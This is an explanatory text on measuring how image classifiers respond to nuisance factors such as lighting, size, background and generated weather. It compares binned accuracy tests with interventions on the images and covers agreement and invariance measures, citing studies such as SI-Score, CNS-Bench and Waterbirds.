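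**Wrong graphs.** A tester may not know the correct graph, so Drenkow and colleagues repeated the analysis after randomly adding or removing up to four arrows. Removing arrows raised the average error by at most about 0.4 points, and adding them raised it by at most 0.04. This makes sense because a missing arrow can cause the tester to leave out a factor she should correct for, while an extra arrow often just adds an unnecessary correction.

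These results are less reassuring than they seem. A graph with five factors has ten possible arrows, so these graphs had about five on average. Removing four would leave little to correct for, yet the estimates remained accurate. That suggests confounding was mild in many of the simulated domains, and a plain comparison of bins might have worked nearly as well. Drenkow and colleagues also changed only the arrows between known factors and didn't test what happens when an important factor is missing from the data.

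The simulation also left out the kind of confounding in the traffic-sign examples. The graphs determined how much damage each photograph received, regardless of what it showed, so photographs of hard classes were no more likely to be noisy or dark than photographs of easy ones. In real collections, a photograph's subject is often related to the conditions it was taken in.

Drenkow and colleagues also applied the method to computer-generated scenes in which they varied the lighting and camera settings. Two programs that separate a scene into objects, SPACE and SPAIR, had similar average scores, but SPACE was less sensitive to most of the factors. A third, GENESISv2, was insensitive to all of them but performed poorly throughout.

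All of these tests used simulated conditions. Drenkow and colleagues explain that public image collections usually lack records of exposure, aperture and ISO, often because someone removed them for privacy or to save space. They also leave open how to check that a graph is right for a real camera. A tester can't correct for a factor that nobody recorded, but if she collects her own images, she can at least save the camera settings, time, place and weather with each file.

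## What does changing the factor directly show?

A tester can rule out confounding properties, even ones nobody recorded, by altering the images herself, which is called an intervention. If she darkens a photograph of a 30 km/h sign, the class, the size of the sign, the blur and the background all stay the same. Any difference in accuracy between the original and darkened versions comes from the darkening, provided that the edit changed nothing else.

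The result describes dark pixels rather than dusk, because darkening a photograph doesn't add the motion blur that often comes with poor light.

### Comparing each image with itself

Let $r_i(v)$ equal 1 if the classifier is right about image $i$ when the factor has value $v$, and 0 if it is wrong. The paired estimate of the effect of changing the factor from $v$ to $\tilde v$ is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_i(\tilde v)-r_i(v)\big]=\frac{g-l}{n},$$

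where $g$ is the number of images that go from wrong to right and $l$ the number that go from right to wrong. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+l-\frac{(g-l)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose a tester darkens 200 traffic signs and gets these invented results:

| | Right when darkened | Wrong when darkened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| Wrong in the original | 2 | 18 | 20 |
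| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, a loss of 6 points with a standard error of about 2.0. If darkening had no effect, each of the 16 answers that changed would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would have a probability of 0.004.

Two bins with 200 different signs each and the same accuracies would give a standard error of 3.4 points and a p-value of about 0.07. Each bin would need almost 590 signs to match the paired test. The paired test is more precise because a sign that is hard in both versions cancels out, whereas in a binned test the number of hard signs in each bin varies by chance.

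Altered copies don't count as new objects. A tester who varies 200 signs across ten brightness levels gets 2,000 images, but still has evidence about only 200 signs.

### Pasting objects onto backgrounds

Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *SI-Score*, cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 nature scenes without prominent objects. They left out objects that were partly hidden or cropped, and put each remaining one on two backgrounds. They then varied one factor at a time:

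| Factor | Values | Held fixed | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1% to 100% of the image area, in steps of 1% | Upright, centred | 92,884 |
| Location | 441 points on a 21 × 21 grid | Upright, 20% of the area | 479,184 |
| Rotation | 18 angles, at each of four sizes | Centred | 39,540 |

Yung and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 that differ in how they rescale their internal values. The version with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects, and the one with batch normalisation was more accurate on objects that filled at least 40% of the image. A plain average over all 100 sizes would give most of the weight to these large objects. They point out that most objects fill less than 40% of an image, which favours group normalisation. An intervention shows the accuracy at each value of the factor, but the tester still has to find out how common each value is in practice.

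For location, they divided the accuracy at each point by the classifier's best accuracy on the grid. Vision Transformers kept more of their accuracy near the edges than convolutional networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. This may be because convolutional networks pad the image's border with zeros. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues had introduced the data set in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), where they found that larger networks and more training data reduced sensitivity to size, location and rotation.

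Pasting doesn't guarantee that the mix of objects stays constant. In the size test, Yung and colleagues kept only images with at least 95% of the object inside the picture, which removed about a quarter of the 122,800 possible images. A long, thin object can't fill most of a picture without sticking out, so the largest sizes probably show mainly compact objects. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing two sizes only on objects that appear at both.

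They didn't apply this rule to the location test, where an object centred on a corner may be only a quarter visible. The drop in accuracy near the edges therefore includes the effect of cropping. Comparisons between classifiers are still fair, since all receive the same images.

Pasted objects can also have unnatural outlines or lighting that doesn't match the scene. Yung and colleagues used cut-outs from real photographs, averaged their results over more than 1,000 combinations of object and background, and compared classifiers with each other instead of relying on absolute accuracy. Averaging reduces the influence of any one odd combination, but it can't remove a flaw that every pasted image shares.

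### Rendering and simple corruptions

A tester can instead render scenes from 3D models, which gives exact control over viewpoint and light. But someone has to build a 3D model for every class, and *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) notes that effects such as snow are very hard to render.

Simple corruptions are easier to produce. ImageNet-C, a widely used collection, applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. The object stays in place and its label is still known. But in *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that results on artificial corruptions carry over to real conditions only to a limited extent, and that these corruptions can't imitate an unusual shape or pose.

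### Generating weather and style

Dünkel and colleagues used an image generator to add realistic changes in gradual steps. Their benchmark has six kinds of weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo). They made the images as follows:

1. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2.0, which generates images from text, to produce pictures that look more like ImageNet's photographs of 100 classes.
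2. For each class and each shift, they trained a small set of extra weights that moves the generator from, say, "fox" towards "fox in heavy snow".
3. They multiplied these weights by a severity $s$ before adding them to the generator's own: $\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{shift}}$.
4. They generated each scene from the same random starting point at severities 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The extra weights were inactive for the first quarter of the process, which kept the layout similar.
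5. They filtered out images that no longer showed the class.

This left 32,028 images at each severity, including zero. The next table gives the accuracy of three of the more than 40 classifiers, averaged over all the shifts. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

| Classifier | Severity 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
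| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |

CLIP is the worst of the three on unaltered images and the best at the highest severity. A test at severity 1 alone would rank it last. Rankings also changed with the severity of a single shift. On paintings, a standard Vision Transformer did better than the other architectures at a low severity and worse at high ones. For the cartoon style, the order was the same at every severity.

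CLIP's advantage may partly come from the filter, which uses CLIP to check whether an image still shows the class. The test is therefore more likely to leave out images that CLIP fails to recognise. The filter also uses DINOv2, another of the models that did especially well.

Dünkel and colleagues compared architectures by dividing each classifier's total loss of accuracy by that of AlexNet, an early neural network. Among networks of similar size with the same training data, the ratio ranged from 0.57 for VMamba, a newer design, to 0.93 for the standard Vision Transformer. They also conclude that self-supervised training, which starts without labels, improves robustness more than additional labelled data does, but the evidence is mixed. The ratio was 0.72 with more labelled data and 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73 for three self-supervised methods. The 0.64 is also doubtful, because the detailed results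 for that model show a loss of 4 points at the highest severity, while its listed accuracies imply 7.

**Failure points.** With several severities of the same scene, a tester can find the smallest one at which the classifier gets the image wrong:

$$s_i^*=\min\{s: f(x_i(s))\neq y_i\}.$$

If a classifier recognises a fox at severities 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. For snow, the failure points were spread over the severities, so classifiers failed gradually. For the cartoon style, most failure points were at 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have switched to predicting "comic book", an ImageNet class.

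A classifier can fail on an image at severity 1.5 and classify it correctly again at 2, but the failure point marks only the first failure. Accuracy at a given severity is therefore at least as high as the share of images that haven't yet reached their failure point.

The severities also have no physical unit. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the images at severity 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. So a failure "in snow" at severity 1 may involve a picture with no obvious snow. The same problem affects bins on a generative model's latent variable.

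### Images that no longer show the class

A strong edit can destroy the object in an image. In a set that Dünkel and colleagues labelled partly by hand, all 2,966 unaltered images showed the right class, but only 2,110 still did at the strongest severity. Counting the other 856 as errors would attribute the generator's failures to the classifier. Filtering too aggressively would overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the valid images a filter discards tend to be the difficult ones.

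The filter combines four measures of similarity, two between the image and a text description and two between the altered and unaltered images. It removes 88% of the invalid images and wrongly discards 12% of the valid ones. A filter based on CLIP's text matching alone removes 90% of the invalid images but discards 36% of the valid ones.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a classifier gets 80% of the 2,110 valid images right and 10% of the 856 invalid ones, and that half of the valid images each filter discards are ones the classifier gets wrong. Applying the published rates then gives:

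| Images used | Valid | Invalid | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images only | 2,110 | 0 | 80% |
| No filter | 2,110 | 856 | 60% |
| CLIP-based filter | 1,350 | 86 | 92% |
| Combined filter | 1,857 | 103 | 80% |

If accuracy on unaltered images is 95%, the true drop is 15 points. The tester would measure a drop of 35 points without a filter and only 3 with the CLIP-based one. The combined filter gives the correct 15 points here partly because its two kinds of error cancel out.

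Dünkel and colleagues found the same pattern with a real ResNet-50. Its measured accuracy was much too low without filtering. The CLIP-based filter made the drop in accuracy look too small, and the combined filter gave a result close to the one on the labelled images. The labelled set covers only snow and cartoons, so the error rates for the other 12 shifts are unknown. In a separate check of 300 images from the finished benchmark, people judged that three didn't show the intended class.

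They also evaluated classifiers only on scenes that remained valid at every severity. This keeps the scenes paired across severities, but it removes the mild versions of any scene that the generator spoiled at a higher severity. If those scenes were harder than average, the measured drop in accuracy is too small.

### Replacing the background

A nuisance factor can also be a category, such as the type of background. Mansouri (2026) studied this case in *Fisher-Glass Learning* with Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, whatever the background. Mansouri trained a MobileNetV3-small network five times with different random seeds.

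For each test image, he cut out the bird and pasted it onto backgrounds from four other images, two of the same type as the original background and two of the opposite type. He filled the hole left by each background's own bird using the surrounding pixels. For waterbirds originally shown on water, average accuracy was 93.2% on new water backgrounds and 40.6% on land backgrounds. The 95% interval for this 52.6-point drop is ±1.4 points, which accounts for differences between training runs but not for the uncertainty from testing only 642 such birds.

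The same-type replacement is the right control because it goes through the same editing. Both versions have a new scene, a repaired hole and the same image compression, and the visible repaired area averages 4.1% of the image in each. Comparing the opposite-type images with the originals, where accuracy was 92.0%, would mix two effects:

$$\underbrace{40.6-92.0}_{-51.4}=\underbrace{(93.2-92.0)}_{+1.2\text{, editing}}+\underbrace{(40.6-93.2)}_{-52.6\text{, background type}}.$$

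Editing made little difference here, but it took the control to show that. If editing had lowered accuracy by 20 points, a tester using the originals as the baseline would have attributed all 20 to the background.

The control can't remove flaws that differ between the two versions. The soft edge of a cut-out bird blends with the new background, so a bluish fringe from the original water could stand out more against a forest than against another lake. Such a fringe is unlikely to account for 52.6 points, but it could matter when the measured effect is small.

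*Noise or Signal* (2020) used a similar control for ImageNet objects. It compared objects on backgrounds from their own broad class with objects on random backgrounds, and accuracy differed by 6.0 to 22.0 points, depending on the classifier. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs the two kinds of image by object, so both images in a pair show the same object at the same place and scale.

### Unfamiliar images and rare combinations

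A classifier can also fail on an altered image that contains all the information needed, because nothing like it appeared in training. Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, trained networks on objects cropped from COCO photographs. A network trained on crops twice the size of the object's box classified 87.3% of such crops correctly, but only 63.0% of crops that fitted the box tightly. A network trained on tight crops classified 86.7% of those correctly, so the tight crops were not much harder in themselves. The first network did worse on them because it had not been trained on objects without their surroundings, or at that scale.

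That loss is still a weakness if the classifier will be used on tight crops. But some interventions produce images that would never occur in use. CNS-Bench applies every shift to all 100 classes, including the hammerhead shark, so its design includes hammerheads in a sandstorm. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing combinations that occur in use and weighting them by how common they are. A waterbird on land is unusual but possible, so the Waterbirds result reveals a failure that could happen in use.

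### Do altered images and bins agree?

Mansouri also reports accuracy on the unaltered images, so his results allow a direct comparison on the same networks:

| Birds | On land, unaltered | On water, unaltered | Difference | Effect of changing the background type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 98.9% | 71.3% | 27.6 points | 26.7 to 26.9 points |
| Waterbirds | 42.3% | 92.0% | 49.7 points | 51.7 to 52.6 points |

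The two methods agree closely within each class, probably because the unaltered images are also composites, with equal numbers of each class on land and on water. The background is therefore unlikely to vary with other properties of the bird. The binned test would be misleading if it pooled the classes. Overall accuracy is about 86% on land and 76% on water, a gap of only 10 points, because the background affects the two classes in opposite directions.

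The comparison for weather is less clear. Zhao and colleagues collected real photographs in which, as far as possible, only one factor was unusual. Their ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 85.2% on ordinary images and 16.0 points less in unusual weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same training images and compared its accuracy on the real weather photographs and on generated ones. It scored 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog on the real photographs. Its accuracy on generated images stayed around 95% up to severity 1.5 and then declined, but even at severity 3 it was higher than on the real photographs.

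Fog was hardest in both tests, although the real set has only 24 foggy images. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on real photographs to other differences, such as image quality and partly hidden objects, which would confound the real test. But the generated images also seem easier from the start, since 95% is well above the 85.2% that Zhao and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs. It is therefore better to compare the drop in each test than the accuracies themselves.

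For faces, the two methods have produced different results. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested a commercial IBM program on photographs of members of parliament, much like those in *Gender Shades*. It classified 98.5% of light-skinned women correctly but only 82.5% of dark-skinned women. The researchers then lightened the skin in the photographs of 212 dark-skinned women and changed nothing else. This corrected only 5 or 9 of the program's answers, depending on the lightening method, which is 2 to 4 points of a 16-point gap. Most of the gap must come from something else that differs between the groups.

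Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion with generated faces in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They trained two gender classifiers, and both made the most errors on dark-skinned women in real photographs. They then generated grids of matched faces that varied in skin colour, hair length and other features. Because the generator sometimes changed more than they intended, they had people label every face and corrected for the remaining differences. In this test, errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but the effect of skin colour seen in the real photographs was absent.

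The two studies disagree about hair. Muthukumar and colleagues cropped it out of the photographs, found that the gap persisted, and concluded that hair wasn't the cause. But they had to use other classifiers because the IBM program didn't allow such crops, so their result doesn't show whether the IBM program relied on hair. On the uncropped photographs, the IBM program correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair.

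A difference in accuracy between groups can remain when images are altered one attribute at a time. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) altered 10,200 generated faces this way and had people judge whether two faces looked like the same person. The three face recognition models it tested were still less accurate on Black and East Asian faces.

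## Does equal accuracy in every bin mean that the classifier is invariant?

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee invariance, because accuracy counts right answers without recording which images they belong to. Suppose a tester photographs 100 traffic signs in dim light and again in bright light. The classifier misreads 10 signs in each condition, but never the same sign twice:

| | Right in bright light | Wrong in bright light | Total |
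|---|---|---|---|
| Right in dim light | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong in dim light | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The classifier is 90% accurate in both lighting conditions, so the accuracy gap is zero. But its predictions for 20 of the 100 signs change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the light changes. A tester could not detect these changes in an ordinary binned test, because each bin contains different signs.

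### Errors that cancel

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, set out the arithmetic. Let $r$ be the share of images that go from right to wrong, $u$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $q$ the share that go from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=u-r, \qquad \text{disagreement}=r+u+q.$$

Losses and gains offset each other in the change in accuracy, but both increase the disagreement. In the example, $r$ and $u$ are both 10% and $q$ is zero, so accuracy stays the same even though 20% of the answers change.

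Accuracy limits how many answers can change between the two conditions. An answer that changes must be wrong in at least one of them, so the disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. With 90% accuracy in each condition, up to 20% of answers can change, which makes the example the worst case. With 99% accuracy, at most 2% can change.

Cha and colleagues observed this kind of cancelling in a classifier that identifies the object in a picture from the weights of a small neural network. The network stores the picture by computing the colour at each position. Many different sets of weights can store the same picture, so rewriting the weights without changing the picture should not change the classifier's answer. On 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, one such rewriting changed 7.3% of a classifier's answers but barely changed its accuracy. A stronger one changed 22.0% of the answers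 but lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, from 57.8% to 54.4%.

Two classifiers can be almost equally accurate on photographs even when only one is close to invariant to shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares two versions of a small image classifier that correctly label 70.4% and 70.5% of ImageNet's unshifted test images. After a random shift of the image in half-pixel steps, the first version kept its answer on 82.0% of images and the second on 98.7%. If an image counts as correct only when the classifier is right at every shift tested, their accuracies are 52.9% and 69.5%.

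### Comparing predictions

The simplest stricter measure is agreement, the share of images on which the classifier gives the same answer before and after a transformation $T$:

$$\mathrm{Agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=f(T(x_i))\big].$$

This measure needs no labels, but a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 100%. Cha and colleagues therefore also report the share of images that a classifier classifies correctly both times, which is 80% for the traffic signs.

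Agreement also ignores confidence. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, propose a measure called effective invariance. If $\hat p$ is the classifier's confidence in its answer to the original image and $\hat p_T$ its confidence in its answer to the transformed one, then

$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_T} & \text{if the two answers are the same,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

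The tester averages this over all images. It is high only if the classifier gives the same answer with high confidence both times.

*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* instead compares the probabilities that the classifier assigns to all the classes. It uses the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{eKLD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid T(x))}\right],$$

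where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $y$ for image $x$. The expectation is over images and transformations. The divergence is zero if the probabilities never change, and larger values mean less invariance.

These measures can disagree. Take a classifier that has to decide between a 30 and an 80 limit, and darken three signs:

| Probability of "30", before → after | Same answer? | Effective invariance | Divergence |
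|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | Yes | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.55 → 0.55 | Yes | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | No | 0 | 0.001 |

The divergence picks up that darkening has weakened the first answer without changing it, but it is small for the third sign, where the answer flips. Deng and colleagues make this objection to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical variant of the same measure. Effective invariance handles the third sign well but penalises the second, where nothing changed.

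That penalty is deliberate, but it means that effective invariance partly measures confidence. Doubling all of a network's raw scores makes its probabilities more extreme and raises its effective invariance without changing any of its answers. For a claim about invariance alone, agreement is easier to interpret. The divergence is a useful addition because it can show a classifier weakening before its answers change.

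### Do more accurate classifiers change their answers less?

More accurate classifiers are generally more invariant. Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet classifiers on eight test sets, rotating the images by 90°, 180° and 270° or removing their colour. On ImageNet's own validation images, the correlation between accuracy and effective invariance was 0.93 for rotation and 0.87 for colour, calculated after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. The rankings of classifiers by accuracy and by effective invariance agreed less closely on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. The rank correlations there were 0.70 for rotation and 0.78 for colour.

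Some of this correlation probably comes from confidence, since better classifiers are often more confident. In an earlier version of their paper, Deng and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence on four test sets. It correlated strongly with accuracy on the ordinary validation images (−0.86), but its correlations on the other three sets were between −0.30 and 0.13. Effective invariance had correlations above 0.9 on all four. The correlation between invariance and accuracy therefore depends heavily on the measure of invariance.

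Recent work finds the same tendency with simpler measures. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that the average consistency of a classifier's predictions under small image changes follows its accuracy. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and found a rank correlation of −0.95 between language models' accuracy and the share of their answers that flipped. Accuracy limits how many answers can flip, but that doesn't fully explain the correlation, which also held among questions that a model got wrong in every order. A low flip rate still didn't imply high accuracy, because a model can keep the same wrong answer.

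A correlation across many models is weak evidence about any one of them. The two versions in *Alias-Free ViT* differ by 0.1 points in accuracy but by almost 17 points in agreement. Deng and colleagues consider a drop in accuracy useful for studying a single model but of limited use for comparing the invariance of several.

Invariance can also vary between a classifier's classes. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. The researchers made 30 training sets of 7,864 images each, with 4,828 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They rotated each character at random, varied its background intensity, or varied its stroke thickness. For all three transformations, the classifiers were less invariant on smaller classes.

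Showing the rare characters more often during training reduced the difference between rare and common characters but didn't remove it, because repeating an image adds no new rotations or backgrounds. In another test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the large classes only had more altered copies of them. The difference remained, so variety seems to matter more than the number of originals. A road-sign classifier could similarly be steady on common signs and sensitive to brightness on rare ones. Common signs would make up most of each bin, so the accuracy gap between bins would look small.

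### Invariant features

A network turns an image into layers of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. Even if the answer stays the same, the features may not. One measure of this, which *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses, is the average relative change in the feature vector $h(x)$:

$$I_T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert h(T(x_i))-h(x_i)\rVert}{\lVert h(x_i)\rVert+\epsilon},$$

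where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The study altered networks' features without changing any of their predictions, so no comparison of predictions could have detected the difference.

This distance would be zero for features that never respond to anything. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), avoided that problem by requiring each unit of the network to be selective. Their test works as follows:

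1. Set a threshold for each unit so that it "fires" on about 1% of random inputs. This share is its global firing rate, $G$.
2. Find the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
3. Transform these inputs slightly and record the share on which the unit still fires. This is its local firing rate, $L$.
4. Divide the two: $S=L/G$.

A unit that fires on 1% of random inputs and 40% of the transformed ones scores 40, out of a maximum of 100 for a unit with that 1% rate. The network's score is the average score of its best units, because different units may be invariant to different things.

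Goodfellow and colleagues used short video clips to get natural changes in position and viewpoint. In a two-layer convolutional network, the score for shifts in position rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second, and the score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3. In another type of network, which had no built-in tolerance to shifts, added layers helped only modestly.

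Jang and colleagues object that the top 1% of a unit's activity leaves out much of what the network relies on. They include every image on which a unit is active enough to matter, which they check by switching off the remaining units and confirming that accuracy hardly falls. If a unit's activity is $a$ on the original image and $b$ on the transformed one, their measure is equivalent to

$$\frac{2\min(a,b)}{a+b}.$$

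It equals 1 if the activity stays the same and 0 if the unit responds to only one of the two versions.

They used it to study networks trained with only some classes transformed, for example with blur. The networks were accurate on transformed images of those classes even when their features weren't invariant, because some units had specialised in the transformed images and others in the originals. The features became invariant only as more classes were transformed in training, and accuracy then also improved on transformed images of the remaining classes. Steady accuracy on classes that were transformed in training is therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform when a factor affects a class in a new way.

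*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) calls a layer equivariant if its features change when an image shifts but still contain all the same information in a rearranged form. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Measures based only on the output can't distinguish lost information from rearranged information.

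Whether a tester needs any of this depends on how she will use the network. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) points out that a classifier can be invariant even when its input features are not, and that this is acceptable if only the classifier matters. The features matter when a developer reuses them for another task. They can also help predict accuracy. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that accuracy on altered images fell roughly linearly as the features of the altered copies spread further apart.

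### The lowest achievable error

A gap isn't always the classifier's fault, since some images are too small or too dark for any observer to read. The lowest achievable error in bin $k$ is the error of an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable class given the image:

$$e_k^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\max_y \Pr(y\mid x)\;\big|\;x\in B_k\big].$$

Here $\Pr(y\mid x)$ is the true probability of the class, not the classifier's estimate. Subtracting $e_k^*$ from the classifier's error leaves the avoidable error.

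Equal accuracy can hide a weakness in one bin when the lowest achievable error differs between bins. Suppose this minimum is 6% for dark signs and zero for bright ones. A classifier with 84% accuracy on dark signs and 90% on bright ones has an accuracy gap of 6 points, but its error is 10 points above the minimum in both bins. If it scored 90% in both, the gap would be zero, but its error would be 4 points above the minimum on dark signs and 10 points above it on bright ones.

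Hoiem and colleagues also caution that the smallest objects are intrinsically harder to detect. But nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so a tester can't calculate the lowest achievable error. The error of any actual observer is an upper bound on it, apart from sampling noise. If people read 97% of the dark signs correctly and the classifier reads 84%, at least 13 points of its error are avoidable. If people also read only 84%, the comparison doesn't show whether any of the error is avoidable.

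*Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation make object recognition harder* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) tested people and networks on the same kinds of variation. The images showed cars, ships, motorcycles and animals rendered from 3D models, which varied in size, position, rotation in the picture plane and rotation in depth. At the strongest of four levels, size and position varied by up to 60% and each rotation by up to 90°. The 89 participants saw each image for 25 milliseconds or less, followed by a blank screen and then a noise pattern that cut short further visual processing.

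The order of difficulty was largely the same for people and two networks. Rotation in depth was hardest, followed by size, rotation in the plane and position. On natural backgrounds at the strongest level of variation, people's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher when objects didn't rotate in depth than when all four factors varied. Kheradpisheh and colleagues suggest that depth rotation and size are hard for both people and networks because they change how much the picture shows, or what it shows.

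That explanation fits the order of difficulty, but missing information can't account for most of the human errors. The networks did better than people, and when only one property varied they scored close to 100% at every level, so the pictures must have contained nearly all the information needed. The networks had some advantages, because the final stage of each had trained on pictures with the same variations and people saw each picture only briefly. A tester who wants human accuracy as a reference should let people look at each picture for as long as they like.

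The order of difficulty also depends on how far each property varies. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, rotated objects in depth, then resized, shifted or turned them in the plane until the total change in pixel values was the same. They recorded 127 neurons in a part of the monkey brain that recognises objects. For larger changes, the neurons tolerated new sizes and positions better than either kind of rotation, and a standard network showed a similar order. Size was easier than rotation in the plane in this study, but harder in the study by Kheradpisheh and colleagues. One likely reason is that matching the pixel changes meant shrinking objects only to about 71% of their size.

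Equal pixel change isn't a perfect standard either. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, JPEG compression changed CIFAR-10 images about half as much as a brightness adjustment, but it flipped 21.7% of predictions, while the brightness adjustment flipped 2.8%. Binned tests have the same problem. The detector that Pais and colleagues tested had a much larger gap for size than for light, but each gap depends on the range of sizes or light levels in the photographs.

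### When the factor is a clue to the label

Enlarging a picture of an apricot doesn't turn it into a peach, so size fits the definition of a nuisance factor. But if a camera always hangs at the same height above a conveyor belt, size is good evidence of which fruit is in the picture, and a classifier that ignores size will make more mistakes.

Suppose the camera photographs 100 small and 100 large fruits. Of the small ones, 90 are apricots and 10 are peaches, and the numbers are reversed for the large ones. In each group, 80% of the pictures are clear enough to identify the fruit at any size. The other 20% are so blurred that size is the only clue. The blurred pictures in each group have the same mix of apricots and peaches as the clear ones.

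A classifier that is fully invariant to size has to guess on the blurred pictures and gets half of them right. A second classifier answers "apricot" for small blurred fruit and "peach" for large blurred fruit, so it gets 90% of them right:

$$\text{ignores size: } 80\%+0.5(20\%)=90\%, \qquad \text{uses size: } 80\%+0.9(20\%)=98\%.$$

Each classifier is as accurate on small fruit as on large, so the accuracy gap is zero for both, and the binned test doesn't distinguish the invariant classifier from the one that relies on size. Resizing the pictures would distinguish them. If the tester enlarges the small fruit and shrinks the large, the classifier that relies on size changes its answer on every blurred picture, and its accuracy falls from 98% to 82%.

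Whether relying on size is a fault depends on how people will use the classifier. Requiring invariance lowers accuracy by 8 points if the camera stays where it is, but relying on size is risky if someone may lower the camera. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes the general point that requiring a representation to be invariant to the nuisance doesn't always produce the best model, because it rules out models that make good use of the nuisance.

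Networks can also learn to rely on clues that exist only in the training data. When Jang and colleagues transformed the training images of only one or a few classes, accuracy on transformed images of those classes was close to 100%, higher than when every class appeared transformed. The network had apparently learned to identify those classes by the transformation, because it also tended to assign transformed images of other classes to them. If the transformation were blur, accuracy on those few classes alone could show no drop across blur bins even though the network relied on blur to identify them.

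### The case for the binned test

Measures of prediction invariance need at least two versions of each image, and for many factors nobody has them. A binned test needs only one version, so it can use existing photographs.

It also answers the question many users have. A road authority that wants to know how many signs cars will misread after dark needs the accuracy on photographs taken after dark. If cars misread 10% of signs in any light, the authority may not care whether they misread the same signs each time. A high agreement score would not reassure it if the repeated answers were wrong.

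*SNAP* (2025), a benchmark for the effects of camera settings, found that every classifier did best on well-exposed photographs and worse on under- and overexposed ones, which is useful to someone setting up a camera. It also found that even the five best models gave inconsistent answers on nearly 10% of scenes that look essentially the same. The average accuracy at each exposure would not show this inconsistency.

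Such changes matter most when a system sees the same object repeatedly, as a car does when it approaches a sign through patches of shade. They can sometimes help. In the example with 100 signs, the classifier reads every sign correctly in one light or the other, so a car that sees a sign in both could in principle work out the right answer. If the classifier instead misread the same 10 signs in the same way every time, its predictions would agree perfectly, but seeing those signs again would not help the car correct the errors.
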